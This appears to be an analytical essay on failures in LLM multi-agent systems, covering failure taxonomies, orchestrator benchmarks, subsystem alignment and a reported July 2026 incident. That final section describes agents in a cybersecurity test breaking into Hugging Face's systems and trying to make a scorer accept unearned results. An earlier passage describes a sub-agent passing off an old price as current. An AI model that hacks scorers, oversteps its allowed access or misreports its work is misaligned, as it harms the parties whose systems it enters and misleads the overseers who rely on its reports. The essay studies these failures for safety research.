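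*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) treats the reported scale of up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps as a company's claim that has not been independently reproduced. Zhang found no method in a collection of 84 works that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. Only one work estimated how the outcome would have changed if an agent had sent a different message, which is close to an intervention test on a single instruction.

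### Classifying failures

In 2025, Cemri and others published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. For an early version, expert annotators studied five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The dataset later grew to more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the share of failures in each of three broad groups, based on more than 200 runs.

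| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.77% | an agent disregards a requirement of the task |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | an agent doesn't pass on information that another needs |
| Verification | 21.30% | an agent accepts a wrong result |

These figures are shares of the observed failures, not how often tasks fail. Clearer roles and better orchestration did not solve the problems, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough either, because a badly organised group of capable agents can still fail. Models have improved much since then, so that conclusion needs retesting.

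The groups don't separate lost objectives from incapacity. An agent may disregard a requirement because it never received it, forgot it, or couldn't meet it. More detailed labels help only a little. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists rates for individual kinds of failure, which it presents as measurements of its own agents: 15.7% for repeated steps, 7.4% for drifting away from the task, and 0.8% for withholding information. Drifting can result from confusion as well as from a lost objective.

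Some failures have nothing to do with objectives. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system whose first step required a list of agents in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter model, 57% of the failures on one set of mathematics problems were format errors that left the system with no final answer. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, so the percentage isn't typical, but it shows that a model's lack of ability can cause many of a system's failures.

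Studies of failed runs are also limited because the lapses they find may be common in successful runs too, in which case they may not have caused the failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, focuses on runs that ended in a wrong answer, which suits its aim of tracing how errors spread.

An experimenter could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If a sub-agent succeeds after reading the hospital's full request, its instruction lacked context. If only a more capable sub-agent succeeds with the same instruction, the first probably wasn't capable enough. If replacing a report with a verified answer to the same subtask doesn't improve the final result, the subtask wasn't helping in that run.

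### Ten orchestrators on the same tasks

SwarmBench tests orchestrators on eight kinds of task with 50 examples each. The tasks include choosing the right files from websites full of near-duplicates, finding the cause of a software fault, and combining papers into a long survey. The orchestrator can't use tools or answer by itself, and it sees only part of the task's context. All ten orchestrators chose their sub-agents from the same set of models.

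Among the orchestrators, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5, and the weakest averaged 25.2. Models from the sub-agent set scored between 17.9 and 24.4 working alone. Gao and colleagues didn't report results for GPT-5.4 working alone, so part of the gap between 24.4 and 50.5 may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger model, not from delegation. Even GPT-5.4 scored only about 10 on finding software faults and on a treasure hunt that needed sub-agents with two different roles.

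A language model also graded how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining the results received the lowest grades overall. In the glove example, this is when the orchestrator would have to notice that two prices are for different order sizes.

On SwarmBench, Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Kimi K2.5 came ninth in average score, with 32.8. This is consistent with a habit of creating needless sub-agents that persisted after the extra rewards ended. But Kimi K2.5 also had to work with unfamiliar sub-agents and could not use tools itself, and either constraint could also explain the result. Qwen3.5, another open model, also ran unusually many sub-agents at once but came third.

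Gao and colleagues compared their system, which runs sub-agents in parallel, with AOrchestra, which also creates sub-agents but runs them one after another. With GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator in both, the parallel system scored higher on understanding many documents (48.8 against 36.0) and on long texts (48.2 against 43.6). The two scored about the same on software faults and web search.

GPT-5.4 then received notes from earlier runs describing useful ways to divide tasks and the strengths of each sub-agent model. Its score on software faults rose from 10.0 to 16.4. Removing the descriptions of the sub-agent models reduced performance more than removing any other part of the notes. Some failures therefore probably came from choosing sub-agents that couldn't do the work, a language-model version of setting unreachable subgoals. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so the gain may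 be smaller elsewhere.

### Stairs without a house

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described the underlying problem before anyone built orchestrators of this kind. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), they call the task of making sure that the parts of an agent don't work against one another "subsystem alignment". They give the example of an agent that builds houses and creates a sub-agent to build stairs. The sub-agent should care about stairs only as part of a house, so its goal has to "point back" to the main goal. But if it had to consider the whole goal, the agent would have a second house-builder inside it, and the problem would be no smaller.

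They also ask how to make a subsystem do a job without giving it an incentive to merely convince the rest of the system that it is doing so. The sub-agent that passed off an old price as current took the easier option of appearing to do its job. A design that relies on the orchestrator to catch this may stop working if the sub-agents become much more capable than the orchestrator.

Demski and Garrabrant think that subgoals an agent sets explicitly might not be very hard to align, provided we know how to delegate goals reliably. They worry more about subsystems that emerge from a search through many possible solutions, because nobody designed their goals. A subtask written by an orchestrator is an explicit subgoal, so it is the easier kind. But training is also a search, and the language model it produced to carry out the subtask may have learned other goals.

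One reply is that a subtask with limited time and resources need not compete with the larger task. Someone who writes a report for a larger project usually tries to write a good one in the time available, using familiar methods, and doesn't take over the project's budget to perfect it. Similarly, an orchestrator can give a sub-agent twenty steps, a search tool and no authority to place orders.

Limiting each subtask seems a good way to keep a sub-agent from pursuing its subgoal at the expense of the overall goal. It helps less with false reports, because a sub-agent can make a false claim in a single step and may be more likely to do so when it runs out of time. Limits on each subtask also don't cap the number of subtasks, so an orchestrator could still run out of budget, as the trailer editor did.

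### Layers of middle managers

Some systems may have orchestrators that report to other orchestrators. In *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, a LessWrong post about human organisations, Raemon argues that extra layers of management do more damage than their number suggests. In a company with only a chief executive and a widget maker, the executive can see whether the company is profitable and the widget maker can see whether the widgets work. A middle manager sees both less directly. With three layers of middle managers, those in the middle layer never talk to anyone who deals directly with a real-world problem.

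Senior managers then have to judge junior ones by visible signs of progress. People who are good at producing these signs get promoted and tend to promote others like themselves. Each generation of staff learns from a culture that the previous one has already distorted, so the losses compound. Raemon admits that the argument is abstract and says readers could fairly ask for data on how often this happens and how large the effect is.

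*Recursive Middle Manager Hell: AI Edition* conjectures that something similar could happen in long chains of AI automation with no human involved, and asks which of the original assumptions would still hold. The loss of contact with reality seems likely to carry over, because an orchestrator in the middle receives only instructions from above and reports from below. Competition for promotion has no direct equivalent, but training could play the same role if developers kept the sub-agents whose reports the orchestrator rated highest. In Kimi K2.5's training, the orchestrator had a single layer of frozen sub-agents, so neither process applies.

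A commenter on the AI post doubts that the comparison is useful, because AI managers may differ too much from human ones. For instance, an AI manager might have time for unlimited meetings and could then supervise far more workers without layers of managers in between. Where layers are necessary, the top orchestrator could still check some results itself, for example by opening a few suppliers' pages.

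### The July 2026 incident

Agents can also adopt a subgoal that no orchestrator gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports the early explanation that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated on site for six days and published its findings in August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and they seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that the agents spent days trying to make the scorer accept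 results they hadn't earned. The evidence about motives calls for some caution because noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

The simpler explanation is that the agents studied the scorer to get a higher score. Knowing how it works could help them do so, and Greenblatt's account suggests that they tried to use this knowledge that way. Learning about the scorer had still decoupled from OpenAI's objective, because it doesn't make an agent better at the skills the test should measure. This subgoal would have decoupled from the score too if the agents had kept studying the scorer after this could no longer help them. An experimenter could check for this by giving similar agents, in a properly isolated test, a full description of a scorer that they know they can't fool. Agents that wanted only a higher score should then return to the assigned tasks.
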